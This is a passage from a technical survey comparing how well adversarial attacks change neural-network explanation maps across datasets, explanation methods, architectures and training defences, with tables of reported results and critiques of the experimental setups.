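Zimmermann and colleagues also measure how often random sampling passes their test, using about as many samples as the attack has steps. If random noise passes easily, the test is little use for judging the attack. The planted unit is hard to activate by chance. For a region of 1,000 features, uniform noise within the budget would have to raise the average by more than 50 standard deviations. A softplus copy with $\beta = 100$ still has a usable derivative at the original image, while one with $\beta = 10{,}000$ does not, so the test also detects a badly chosen $\beta$.

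## Comparing success rates across datasets and kinds of data

Attacks change explanation maps more on some datasets than on others. Few published comparisons keep the network, the attack budget and the success criterion fixed, which is necessary to tell whether the data cause the difference.

### Image size

Ghorbani and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. As on ImageNet, the top-k and centre-of-mass attacks had similar effects, both did more damage than random noise, and integrated gradients were the hardest to attack. But the maps changed less, and Ghorbani and colleagues take this as support for their argument that inputs with more features are more fragile.

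The two experiments differed in more than image size:

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | SqueezeNet, already trained | Six convolutional layers, trained for the experiment (73% accuracy) |
| Classes | 1,000 | 10 |
| Top-k intersection | Top 1,000 pixels, about 2% of the image | Top 100 pixels, about 10% of the image |
| Baseline for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | One average value per colour channel | Average image |

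The choice of k favours CIFAR-10, where even unrelated maps would share about 10% of their top pixels, compared with 2% on ImageNet. The network could matter more than this difference, because SqueezeNet might be easier to attack at any image size.

Later results partly fit the dimension argument. When Kamath and colleagues attacked integrated gradients, the top-k intersection fell most on ImageNet, less on 128×128 flower images, and least on 28×28 Fashion MNIST images. Differences in chance level are too small to explain this order. But each dataset needs its own network, so differences between the networks could again explain it.

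The attack of Babadi and Karimipour (2026) on CLIP separates the two better, because CLIP resizes every image to the same number of pixels. On the same three versions of CLIP, it displaced far more of the top patches on ImageNet than on Flickr30k, and image size cannot explain that gap. (CLIP's maps are not gradient-based, so this is only indirect evidence about gradient maps.)

The dimension argument could be tested directly by training one architecture on the same photographs at several sizes, with k fixed at 2% of the pixels and the same budget per colour value. If the argument holds, doubling the side length should double the relative change in the scores, as long as the changes are small, because the square root of the number of features is proportional to the side length.

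### Records and brain networks

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, which introduced the training method R2ET, applies the same attacks to seven datasets. Three contain records about people: Adult (census data), Bank (marketing calls) and COMPAS (criminal records). The researchers explain the predictions of networks with one hidden layer on these three datasets and of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

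For the other three datasets, they use Siamese networks, which take two inputs and predict whether both belong to the same class. The inputs are handwritten digits from MNIST or brain networks from the ADHD and BP datasets. Each brain network is a graph with 116 nodes in ADHD or 82 in BP, and its map has one score for each possible connection. The maps are gradient times input for brain networks and plain gradients for all other data.

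One attack maximises the squared distance between the maps. The other, a ranking attack, minimises the sum of the gaps between the original top k features and all the others:

$$\sum_{i \le k} \; \sum_{j > k} \big( h_i(x') - h_j(x') \big),$$

where the features are numbered by their original rank. Both attacks limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, to 5 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for the other datasets. These are the average top-k intersections for ordinary models:

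| Data | Scores per map | k | Squared-distance attack | Ranking attack | Ranking attack, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 8 | 87.7% | 87.6% | 0.83 |
| Bank | 18 | 8 | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0.69 |
| COMPAS | 16 | 8 | 99.7% | 84.2% | 0.68 |
| BP | 3,321 | 50 | 88.9% | 69.4% | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 50 or 100 | 68.3% | 66.5% | 0.63–0.65 |
| MNIST | 784 | 50 | 64.0% | 59.0% | 0.56 |
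| ADHD | 6,670 | 50 | 81.1% | 45.5% | 0.45 |

(The paper gives both values of k for CIFAR-10.)

On the ADHD dataset, the ranking attack removes more than half of the top connections, while the squared-distance attack leaves four fifths of them in place. A tester who ran only the squared-distance attack would therefore overestimate how many are safe.

The last column corrects for chance, which the paper does not do. With 16 features and k = 8, two unrelated maps share half of their top features on average. If $m$ is the average intersection and $d$ the number of scores, the corrected value is

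$$\frac{m - k/d}{1 - k/d},$$

which is 0 for unrelated maps and 1 for identical ones. Before the correction, Bank and COMPAS look much more robust than BP. After it, the three are level.

Changing k has a similar effect. On COMPAS, the intersection for the ordinary model rises from 78% to 84% as k goes from 5 to 8, but the corrected value stays at 0.68. On Bank, the intersection is 98% for k = 2 and 81% for k = 5. The researchers attribute this to the gaps between scores, since the most important feature on Bank scores far higher than the rest.

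The averages also put bounds on the success rates. If success means that at least half of the top k features drop out, the ranking attack succeeded at most 25% of the time on Adult, 32% on COMPAS, 34% on Bank and 82% on MNIST. On ADHD, the rate could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

Three details of the experiment make these figures hard to carry over to other tests:

- **The search on the records may have been defective.** These networks use leaky ReLU units, which have a small slope instead of none for negative inputs, and a sigmoid at the output. Between kinks, moving the input multiplies all derivatives by the same factor, so the ranking cannot change. The derivative of the objective then mostly points towards inputs on which the model is more confident, where all the gaps shrink together. Unless the attack used a softplus copy, it crossed the kinks that reorder the features only by luck.
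- **The changed records may be impossible.** The researchers converted the columns to binary features, and a perturbation of length 1 can change 16 of them by 0.25 each. Nobody is a quarter married.
- **The image budget was probably tiny.** The SmoothGrad noise in the same paper has a standard deviation of 25.5, which suggests colour values from 0 to 255. On that scale, a length of 5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour value by 0.09, about a ninetieth of $\varepsilon = 8$. Saving the image would round such a change away.

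Changing the explanation method can also reverse the ranking of the datasets. With integrated gradients, the intersection for ordinary models falls to 72% on Adult and rises to 83% on MNIST.

### Training that helps on one kind of data

R2ET subtracts the gaps between the top k features and the others from the training loss, so that training widens them. The full method also adds a penalty on the Hessian, and one version leaves it out. The paper compares both with softplus units, with a Hessian penalty alone, and with a fast form of adversarial training. These are the average intersections under the ranking attack:

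| Data | Ordinary | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Adversarial training | R2ET | R2ET without Hessian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 97.4% | 87.1% | 68.4% | 92.1% | 97.5% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 95.4% | 78.4% | 80.0% | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.5% | 82.6% | 84.2% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| BP | 69.4% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 67.2% | 77.1% | 61.6% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
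| MNIST | 59.0% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 56.0% | 85.7% | 82.8% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 42.5% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 71.6% | 60.7% |

Softplus units helped greatly on the records but hardly at all on the other data. The Hessian penalty helped on images and brain networks but made results slightly worse on all three sets of records. A defence that works on one kind of data, such as credit records, may therefore do nothing for another, such as scans.

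To explain differences between models, the researchers measure what they call thickness. For each pair of a top-k feature and a feature outside the top k, they record the share of the straight line from the original input to the attacked one on which the top-k feature ranks higher. Thickness is the average of this share over all pairs. Within each dataset, the model with the highest thickness also had the highest intersection.

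Thickness is a poor guide to intersection across datasets. The ordinary models have almost the same thickness on ADHD (0.926) and BP (0.928), but their intersections are 45.5% and 69.4%. One likely reason is that the ADHD average covers about 331,000 pairs, most of which involve connections that never come close to the top 50.

The dimension argument doesn't explain the gap between ADHD and BP either. ADHD maps have twice as many scores as BP maps, but the argument applies only when each feature has its own limit on how much it can change, and this attack limits the total length of the perturbation instead.

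### Text

A text classifier's input is words, which can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.03. The network looks up a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding. An explanation method can score each word by adding up the derivatives with respect to its embedding. But a small step along the gradient usually leads to an embedding that doesn't belong to any word, so the attack has to replace whole words.

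Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, do this with an attack called TextExplanationFooler:

1. Set the embedding of each word to zero in turn and measure how much the map changes. Sort the words by this change.
2. Take the first word on the list, skipping common words such as "the", and look up 15 words with similar embeddings. Keep those that are the same part of speech.
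3. Try each candidate in the text and discard any that changes the predicted label.
4. Keep the candidate that lowers the Pearson correlation with the original map the most, if it improves on the best result so far.
5. Go on to the next word until the share of replaced words reaches the budget.

This query-only attack needs little more than 100 queries for a 45-word news item with a 10% budget, if every word it tries yields a replacement. Its weakness is that it never revises an earlier choice.

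When an attack may replace only a few words, a tester can do better by trying every possible replacement. With 15 candidates per word, there are 675 ways to replace one word in a 45-word text and 222,750 ways to replace two. If none of them changes the map enough, the tester has proved that no attack of that size can succeed with those candidates. Such a proof is rarely possible for images.

Ivankay and colleagues tested five English datasets: AG's News (news items in four categories), MR and IMDB (film reviews), Yelp (reviews with one to five stars) and Fake News (articles of 919 words on average). For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, two recurrent networks and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet), though they report no accuracy for XLNet on Yelp. They attacked plain gradients and integrated gradients on all six networks, and attention weights on four of them.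 The attacks could change up to 40% of the words.

On every dataset, the attack lowered the average correlation more than random synonyms did. No network was clearly more robust than the others for plain or integrated gradients. The averages appear as curves rather than as a single success rate. The attack sometimes needs only a few word changes. In one film review, it replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage", and the correlation fell to 0.18.

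Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing the right word to replace, since the attack weakened more when it picked synonyms at random than when it picked words at random. Ivankay and colleagues also compiled fixed lists of replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "avowed" for "said". Applying these lists lowered the correlation without querying the attacked model.

Such replacements are easy to notice, so a second attack, from *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), takes its candidates from a language model that predicts hidden words from their context. In the sentence "press the delete key", the older attack replaced "press" with "newspaper", which gave a correlation of 0.6, while the new attack replaced it with "hit", which gave −0.05.

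Ivankay and colleagues score both attacks by the change in the map divided by the change in the text. The new attack's scores were mostly 30–50% higher when they measured the text change by sentence similarity, and 50–150% higher when they measured it by how unlikely the text is under a language model. These are not gains in success rate. The ratio is unstable when the text changes little, because raising the similarity from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the score even if the map stays the same.

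A successful attack means less for text than for images, because the replaced word is part of the evidence for the classification. In one sports item, the new attack changed "the streak" to "the steelers", the name of a football team. The sentence similarity was still 0.97, but the text now contains a different reason to classify it as sports news, so a different explanation map may be correct. People need to check that the meaning stayed the same when success rates are measured for text.

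Sinha and colleagues (2021) worked on the same problem at the same time. Ivankay and colleagues credit them with also showing that small changes to a text can alter its explanation.

### Security data

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four systems that detect malware or vulnerable code. They rated all six as weak against attacks, but based this on earlier papers and ran no attacks themselves. Their study therefore gives reasons why such attacks are difficult, but no success rate.

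The first reason is that many features are binary. One of the systems checks whether an Android app requests certain permissions, such as sending text messages. Each permission is recorded as 1 or 0, and changing that value by 0.03 wouldn't correspond to any app. The smallest possible change is to flip one feature, so the perturbation budget has to be a number of flips.

Second, the changed input has to work. Two of the systems read program code, as a sequence of instructions or source-code tokens. Warnecke and colleagues expect that existing attacks would mostly produce broken code. An attacker could add a permission that an app never uses, but removing one it needs would break the app.

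These obstacles don't make the explanations robust. A tester can adapt the word-replacement search by listing changes that keep the program working, trying each one, and keeping the one that alters the explanation most without changing the label.

For small inputs, the tester can again try everything. One of the four systems judges PDF files by 135 binary features, and there are 410,175 ways to flip up to three of them. Warnecke and colleagues measured 7.8 microseconds per gradient map on this system when processing files in bulk, so checking all of these variants would take a few seconds per file. If none changes the map enough, no working PDF within three flips does either. If some do, the tester still has to find out whether a real file can have those features.

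### Chest X-rays

Researchers tested two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, on chest X-rays for five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. They measured the quality of the predictions by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to an X-ray with the finding than to one without it, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

The first test reverses the usual attack by changing the prediction while keeping the map. On ResNet-152, the AUC fell from between 0.83 and 0.93 to 0.09 or less for all seven explanation methods, which means the model scored the negative image above the positive one in almost every pair. The maps still had an SSIM of 0.74 to 0.92 with the originals, so a radiologist would have seen much the same highlighted regions next to the opposite prediction.

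The second test is a targeted attack that moves the map to a chosen region. The AUC changed by no more than about 0.01. These are the ranges of average SSIM over the five findings on ResNet-152:

| Explanation method | SSIM with target | SSIM with original |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.94 | 0.37–0.68 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78–0.86 | 0.41–0.62 |
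| Grad-CAM | 0.61–0.73 | 0.23–0.39 |

Grad-CAM matched the target worst but moved furthest from the original, so its low similarity to the target is no sign of stability.

For plain gradients, the SSIM between the manipulated and original maps was 0.37 for fluid in the lungs and 0.68 for fluid around them, although both attacks matched their targets equally well. The target for fluid around the lungs was probably already more similar to the original map. A comparison of targeted attacks between datasets has to include this starting similarity, because a map will look robust if its target already resembled it.

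The researchers also tested whether images made to fool integrated gradients fool other methods. Their tables for this test repeat the same numbers for all five findings, probably because of a copying error, so the tables cannot show differences between findings.

### The results side by side

The table covers ordinary models only. "Length" is the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

| Data | Model | Explanation method | Budget | Criterion | Result after attack |
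|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | Gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 8 of 255 per colour value | Top-1,000 intersection | Well below random noise, which left under 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Six convolutional layers | Same three | Several, per colour value | Top-100 intersection | Less change than on ImageNet |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | Gradients | Length 5 | Top-50 or top-100 intersection | 66.5% |
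| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | Gradient times input | 0.03 of the range per colour value | Pearson correlation | 0.02 |
| MNIST, pairs | Siamese convolutional network | Gradients | Length 1 | Top-50 intersection | 59.0% |
| Adult, Bank, COMPAS | One hidden layer | Gradients | Length 1 | Top-8 intersection | 87.6%, 83.0%, 84.2% |
| ADHD, BP | Siamese graph network | Gradient times input | Length 1 | Top-50 intersection | 45.5%, 69.4% |
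| Five text datasets | Six networks | Gradients, integrated gradients | Up to 40% of words | Pearson correlation | Lower than with random synonyms |
| Malware and vulnerable code | Four systems | Six methods | None | None | No attack |
| Three sets of medical images (Repetto and colleagues, 2026) | Four convolutional networks | Gradients | 2 of 255 per colour value | SSIM with original | 0.27–0.45 |
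| Chest X-rays | ResNet-152 | Integrated gradients | Imperceptibly small | SSIM with original | 0.40–0.47 |
| Pets and flowers (Zaher and colleagues, 2024) | Three networks | Integrated gradients | No fixed limit | SSIM with original | 0.35–0.48 |

ADHD and BP are the most comparable pair because they share the same type of network, explanation method, budget and k. The difference of 24 percentage points between them is probably real, though the ADHD model also predicts better (AUC 0.76 against 0.69). The three sets of records can be compared with one another after correcting for chance, if the search worked equally well on all of them.

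Under a targeted attack, integrated gradients gave nearly the same similarity for chest X-rays as for photographs of pets and flowers. This suggests that medical images are about as easy to attack as ordinary photographs, but the evidence is weak because the targets and perturbation sizes differed.

The remaining rows do not support a ranking of datasets, because results on a single dataset can vary widely with the attack. On CIFAR-10, two thirds of the top pixels stayed in place under a very small perturbation, but the correlation with the original map fell almost to zero when Huang and colleagues used a larger perturbation budget and a long query-only search. Text attacks cannot be matched to either budget, because nobody has established how many replaced words are equivalent to a change of 8 in every colour value.

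## Comparing success rates across models, training and explanation methods

Even on a single dataset, attack results vary with the explanation method, the model's architecture, and how the model was trained. Most studies that compare these factors report average distances between explanation maps rather than success rates.

### Explanation methods

Integrated gradients have resisted attacks best, and plain gradients worst. Integrated gradients were the hardest of three methods to attack in experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, and the hardest of four on every CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues tested. The ranking of guided backpropagation varies. It was among the easiest methods to attack on MNIST, but the hardest to steer towards a target on VGG16 and MobileNet.

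Mehrpanah and colleagues ran the same white-box attack against six explanation methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). They trained both models on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They scaled both explanation maps to length 1 and measured the distance between them, which is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ for an angle $\alpha$ between the maps. The distance is 0 if the maps point the same way, 1 at 60 degrees and 2 if they are opposite. The results are averages over 500 images.

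| Explanation method | ResNet-50, attack | ResNet-50, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

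On ResNet-50, random noise changed three of the six maps more than the attack did. Either the noise was larger than the attack's perturbations, or the attack's search missed inputs that would have changed the maps much more.

Two settings may have weakened the search. The attack has a Euclidean budget of 1 but takes only ten steps of 0.01, so if each step has that length, it covers at most a tenth of the budget. It also does not use a softplus copy of the network. Because Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the probability, the search still gets a direction on a ReLU network like ResNet-50, but that direction comes only from the curvature of the softmax and misses the jumps in the gradient at the ReLU kinks. The ResNet-50 columns are therefore weak evidence for ranking the explanation methods, apart from the poor result for plain gradients, which agrees with other tests.

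The formula for integrated gradients shows why averaging along a path usually helps. Let $p_t = \bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})$ be a point on the path from the baseline to the input. If the attack adds $\delta$ to the input, the score of feature $i$ changes by

$$\delta_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(p_t + t\delta)}{\partial x_i}\,dt \;+\; (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \left[\frac{\partial S(p_t + t\delta)}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial S(p_t)}{\partial x_i}\right]dt.$$

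The first term is small because $\delta_i$ is small. The second term averages the change in the derivative over the whole path, and the perturbation shrinks towards the baseline. Averaging doesn't help when the perturbation moves the whole path across a kink at once, as in the max example with a zero baseline.

Averaging over noise works differently. If the gradient's length never exceeds $L$, then Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ limits the change in the expected SmoothGrad map to about

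$$0.8\, L\, \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}.$$

In the max example, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a perturbation of length 0.014, the limit is 0.11 and the true change is 0.08. Without noise, the change is 1.41. But on a 224×224 colour image, a budget of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ allows a perturbation of length 12.2. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the limit is then $65L$, which has no effect because two gradients of length at most $L$ can differ by at most $2L$. SmoothGrad may still help at this budget, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

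### More faithful methods needed larger perturbations

He, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* whether faithful methods are also harder to attack. The usual test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scored features and measures how far the prediction falls. On CIFAR-10, deleting random pixels lowered the prediction more than deleting the pixels picked by any of their ten methods, so the test could not separate good methods from bad ones.

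They replaced it with three tests based on trends. Two of these use a backdoor, a small pattern such as a white square that makes the model predict a chosen class.

- While the model learns the backdoor, the explanation should highlight the square more and more.
- When the tester adds the square to an image piece by piece, the highlighted share of the square should grow along with the prediction.
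- During ordinary training, the explanation should change less as the model's loss settles.

The score for each test is the correlation between the known trend and the trend in the explanations. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.62 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for a variant that combines them with squared SmoothGrad.

He and colleagues then used the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, with a softplus copy at $\beta = 30$, to move the explanation maps of ResNet18 models to a square in the top left corner. Integrated gradients required a larger change to the image than plain gradients, but the attack still manipulated them without visibly changing the image. He and colleagues conclude that manipulating more faithful methods takes a larger perturbation budget.

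Only two methods support that conclusion, because the search directly attacked only plain and integrated gradients. The other methods were tested on the images it produced. Another explanation, unrelated to faithfulness, is that with a black baseline, an attack on integrated gradients has to brighten a dark corner before the corner can score highly.

LIME and Anchor, a method that searches for rules under which the prediction stays the same, resisted the attack on CIFAR-10. Nobody adapted the attack to either method, so this shows only that images made to fool plain gradients did not fool them. Such images often fool related methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe work in which an attack on one gradient-based explanation also fooled others. He and colleagues found Tiny ImageNet easier to manipulate than CIFAR-10 and attribute this to its more varied features, but the attack on Tiny ImageNet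 also ran for 500 steps instead of 100.

### What training can penalise

A developer can also keep the explanation method and change the model. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a budget:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(x + \delta, y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation moves every feature in the direction of its derivative's sign, so the inner maximum is about

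$$\ell(x, y) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

This penalises large derivatives. It does not directly penalise derivatives that change quickly from one input to the next.

In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen, Wu and colleagues penalise attributions instead. *FAR* (2020), which places several such methods in one framework, writes out one version of their loss:

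$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\|_p < \varepsilon} \|\text{IG}(x, x')\|_1.$$

Here $\text{IG}(x, x')$ are integrated gradients of the loss, with the original input $x$ as the baseline. They attribute the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$ to individual features. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of these attributions, weighted by $\lambda$.

If the attributions keep their signs, they sum to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, and with $\lambda = 1$ the objective is ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training controls attributions only weakly, because large changes with opposite signs can cancel. In the max example, moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) gives attributions of −0.005 and 0.005 for the output, which sum to zero even though their absolute values sum to 0.01.

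Other penalties compare the explanation maps directly. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) adds a term to an existing robust-training loss, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between the integrated gradients maps of the original and perturbed inputs. Curvature penalties use the Hessian.

The max function shows how much these choices differ. The smooth version's map with $\beta = 1$ barely changes between the two inputs, while the ReLU version's map swaps completely, so a useful penalty should be larger for the ReLU version. The loss here is minus the output, and the budget is 0.01.

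| Penalty | Smooth version | ReLU version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise in loss (adversarial training) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest sum of absolute attributions (Chen and colleagues) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Squared length of the gradient | 0.50 | 1 |
| Size of the Hessian at the original input | 0.50 | 0 |
| One minus the cosine similarity of the two integrated gradients maps | 0.0001 | 1 |

The top two penalties do not distinguish between the versions. The Hessian penalty is lower for the fragile one because it is zero away from the kink, so it makes sense only with smooth units. Comparing the maps separates the versions best, but during training this requires searching for the input whose map differs most. Deep networks can behave differently from this function, but the example shows that a penalty with "attribution" in its name does not necessarily penalise the swap.

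*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trains models on perturbations that attack the gradient map. On MNIST, giving these perturbations more weight in the loss made the maps much more robust and hardly affected accuracy. MNIST is an easy dataset, so accuracy could drop more on others.

A defence built into training changes the model's weights, so an attack that uses the trained model's derivatives is already partly adapted to the defence. But the attack's search can still work less well on one model than on another.

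### Training with a higher learning rate

Mehrpanah and colleagues (May 2026) argue that developers can get more robust gradient maps without any penalty just by raising the learning rate $\eta$, the size of training steps. Stochastic gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if the loss does not curve too sharply as the weights change. For a squared-error loss, earlier work puts the limit on total curvature in the weights at about $2/\eta$.

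Curvature in the weights limits curvature in the input because the first layer multiplies the two. A small change to the input has the same effect as a suitable small change to the first layer's weights, so a model that hardly responds to one hardly responds to the other. Together, these results limit the average of the largest input curvature to about

$$\frac{2}{c\,\eta},$$

where $c$ depends on the sizes of the weights and of the layers' outputs. The argument assumes that training has nearly converged and that $c$ does not fall as $\eta$ rises. It describes a trend, not a guarantee for any one network, and it may fail for optimisers that adapt their step sizes.

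The experiments compare seven ways of training both networks, with each run stopped at about the same training loss. Sensitivity is the distance used in the table above, measured for plain gradients.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | Attack | Noise | ViT-B/16 accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 73% | 0.07 |
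| Penalty on the squared gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 59% | 0.06 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change to the weights. The gradient penalty did about as well as the higher learning rate but made training roughly four times slower. (With ten classes, the 10% accuracy in the last row is no better than guessing.)

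If success means turning the map by at least 60 degrees, the averages imply that the attack succeeded on at most 61% of images for the ordinary ResNet-50 and at most 10% for the version trained with a higher learning rate. The true difference could be smaller. For the four versions of ResNet-50 with the lowest sensitivity under attack, noise changed the map more than the attack did. The higher learning rate reduced sensitivity by a factor of six when measured with the attack, but by a third when measured with noise. A longer search on a softplus copy of each network would show how much of the improvement is real.

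The perturbations were also tiny. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1 in standardised units, spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, changes each colour value by about 0.15 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is about a fiftieth of $\varepsilon = 8$.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues (March 2026) combine adversarial training with a block that blurs an early layer's feature maps. The block applies a Gaussian filter to each map, combines the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original maps. Blurring should suppress fine fluctuations that make the input gradient unstable.

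They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the block. The networks were a small convolutional network for Fashion MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Adversarial training cost a lot of accuracy, and the block recovered little of it:

| Data | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
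| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

When Gaussian noise was added without changing the prediction, adversarial training kept the explanation maps more similar to the originals by SSIM, and the block increased this similarity further. The experiments did not include attacks on the explanations, so they give no success rate and cannot show that the defence works against a search for perturbations that change the explanation.

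A second measure, relative output stability, worsened instead. It compares the change in the map with the change in the model's outputs, and lower values are better. For plain gradients on CIFAR-10, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 with adversarial training and was 2.54 with the block. On Fashion MNIST, it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 with adversarial training and was 11.77 with the block.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations less stable relative to the model's outputs. The measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the outputs, which adversarial training is designed to reduce. If the explanation changes as much as before but the outputs change half as much, the measure rises. The rise is therefore poor evidence that the explanations became easier to attack.

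### Why adversarially trained networks give sparse maps

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) notes that robust networks tend to have clearer gradient maps than ordinary ones. Their maps are also sparser, with most of the score on a few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) gives a mathematical account of this sparsity.

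Their starting point is the penalty $\varepsilon \sum_i |\partial \ell/\partial x_i|$. The absolute values come from the separate limit for each feature. With a limit on Euclidean length, the penalty would be the length of the gradient instead. Penalizing a sum of absolute values pushes many terms towards zero, whereas penalizing Euclidean length mainly shrinks all the terms.

The theorem covers two-class classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units. It applies as the number of training examples and hidden units grows while the budget and the weight decay shrink at linked rates. In this limit, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimizes a weighted sum of the average sum of absolute derivatives and a measure of the network's complexity. Its training objective resembles that of adversarial training but is identical only for certain losses.

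Lunk and colleagues checked the prediction on deeper networks, using a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with five random starts and published ResNet50 models for ImageNet. Larger training budgets gave smaller and sparser gradients and lower accuracy on unperturbed images. Small budgets already made the gradients sparser with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the increase in sparsity could be an artefact of counting derivatives below a fixed threshold, since shrinking all of them also raises that count. But a second measure, which ignores scale, showed the same trend. This measure did not rise with more weight decay or with adversarial training under a Euclidean limit, which is consistent with the theory.

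None of this tests resistance to attacks on the map. In the max example, the ReLU version's map is sparser, but the smooth version's is steadier. A penalty on the sum of absolute derivatives would not favour either version, because that sum is 1 for both.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Mehrpanah and colleagues made the most controlled comparison of the two architectures, using the same images, attack settings and measure for both. For plain gradients, the attack changed the ResNet-50's maps more than five times as much as the transformer's. The researchers had replaced the transformer's usual smooth units with ReLUs, so smoother units cannot explain the gap.

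The search was probably easier on the ViT, because its attention layers curve even between kinks and so give the search a direction that the ResNet-50 lacks. The true gap could therefore be even larger than the measured one. However, the ViT was less accurate, and the two networks had different learning rates. Learning rate strongly affected sensitivity in the same experiments.

Pesce and colleagues tested a single-step attack, which makes larger changes, on a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B16. It changed the plain gradient maps of both models by almost the same amount. In both studies, random noise changed the transformer's maps less. The transformer's maps therefore appear more stable under small accidental changes, but it is unclear which architecture better resists a strong attack.

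Developers often explain transformers with attention weights instead of gradients, and the advice on training may reverse for these explanations. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a higher learning rate concentrates attention on fewer parts of the image, which can make attention maps easier to change. Replacing the softmax in the attention layers with a version whose weights need not add up to one restored the benefit of a higher learning rate, but developers who do this cannot reuse pretrained weights.

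### Language models and vision-language models

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no attacks on gradient-based explanations of large language models, and therefore no success rates. For vision-language models, the closest result is the attack on CLIP, whose explanation maps are not gradients. Babadi and Karimipour describe it as the first systematic demonstration that an attacker can steer CLIP's explanation maps without changing its predictions, but they do not report how often the attack succeeds.

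For text, Ivankay and colleagues attacked classifiers up to the size of BERT and its relatives. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, attacked a different kind of explanation, the selection made by a rationalisation model. Such a model first selects some words or sentences and then makes its prediction from those alone. The attack uses the model's gradients to choose five groups of five tokens and inserts the same groups into every text in a dataset.

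The models were vulnerable to attack across 200 combinations of models, datasets and settings. Their explanations, which are selections from the text, were easier to manipulate when the models used BERT, a more capable encoder, or were trained on selections made by people. The BERT result may not carry over to gradient maps or to much larger models.

### Do robust predictions come with robust explanations?

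Robust predictions don't guarantee robust explanations, or vice versa. Changing each feature by at most 0.01 changes the output of the max function by at most 0.01, but it can switch the function's gradient map from one feature to another. No attack can change a linear classifier's gradient map, but a small change to any input near the boundary between two classes can flip the predicted label.

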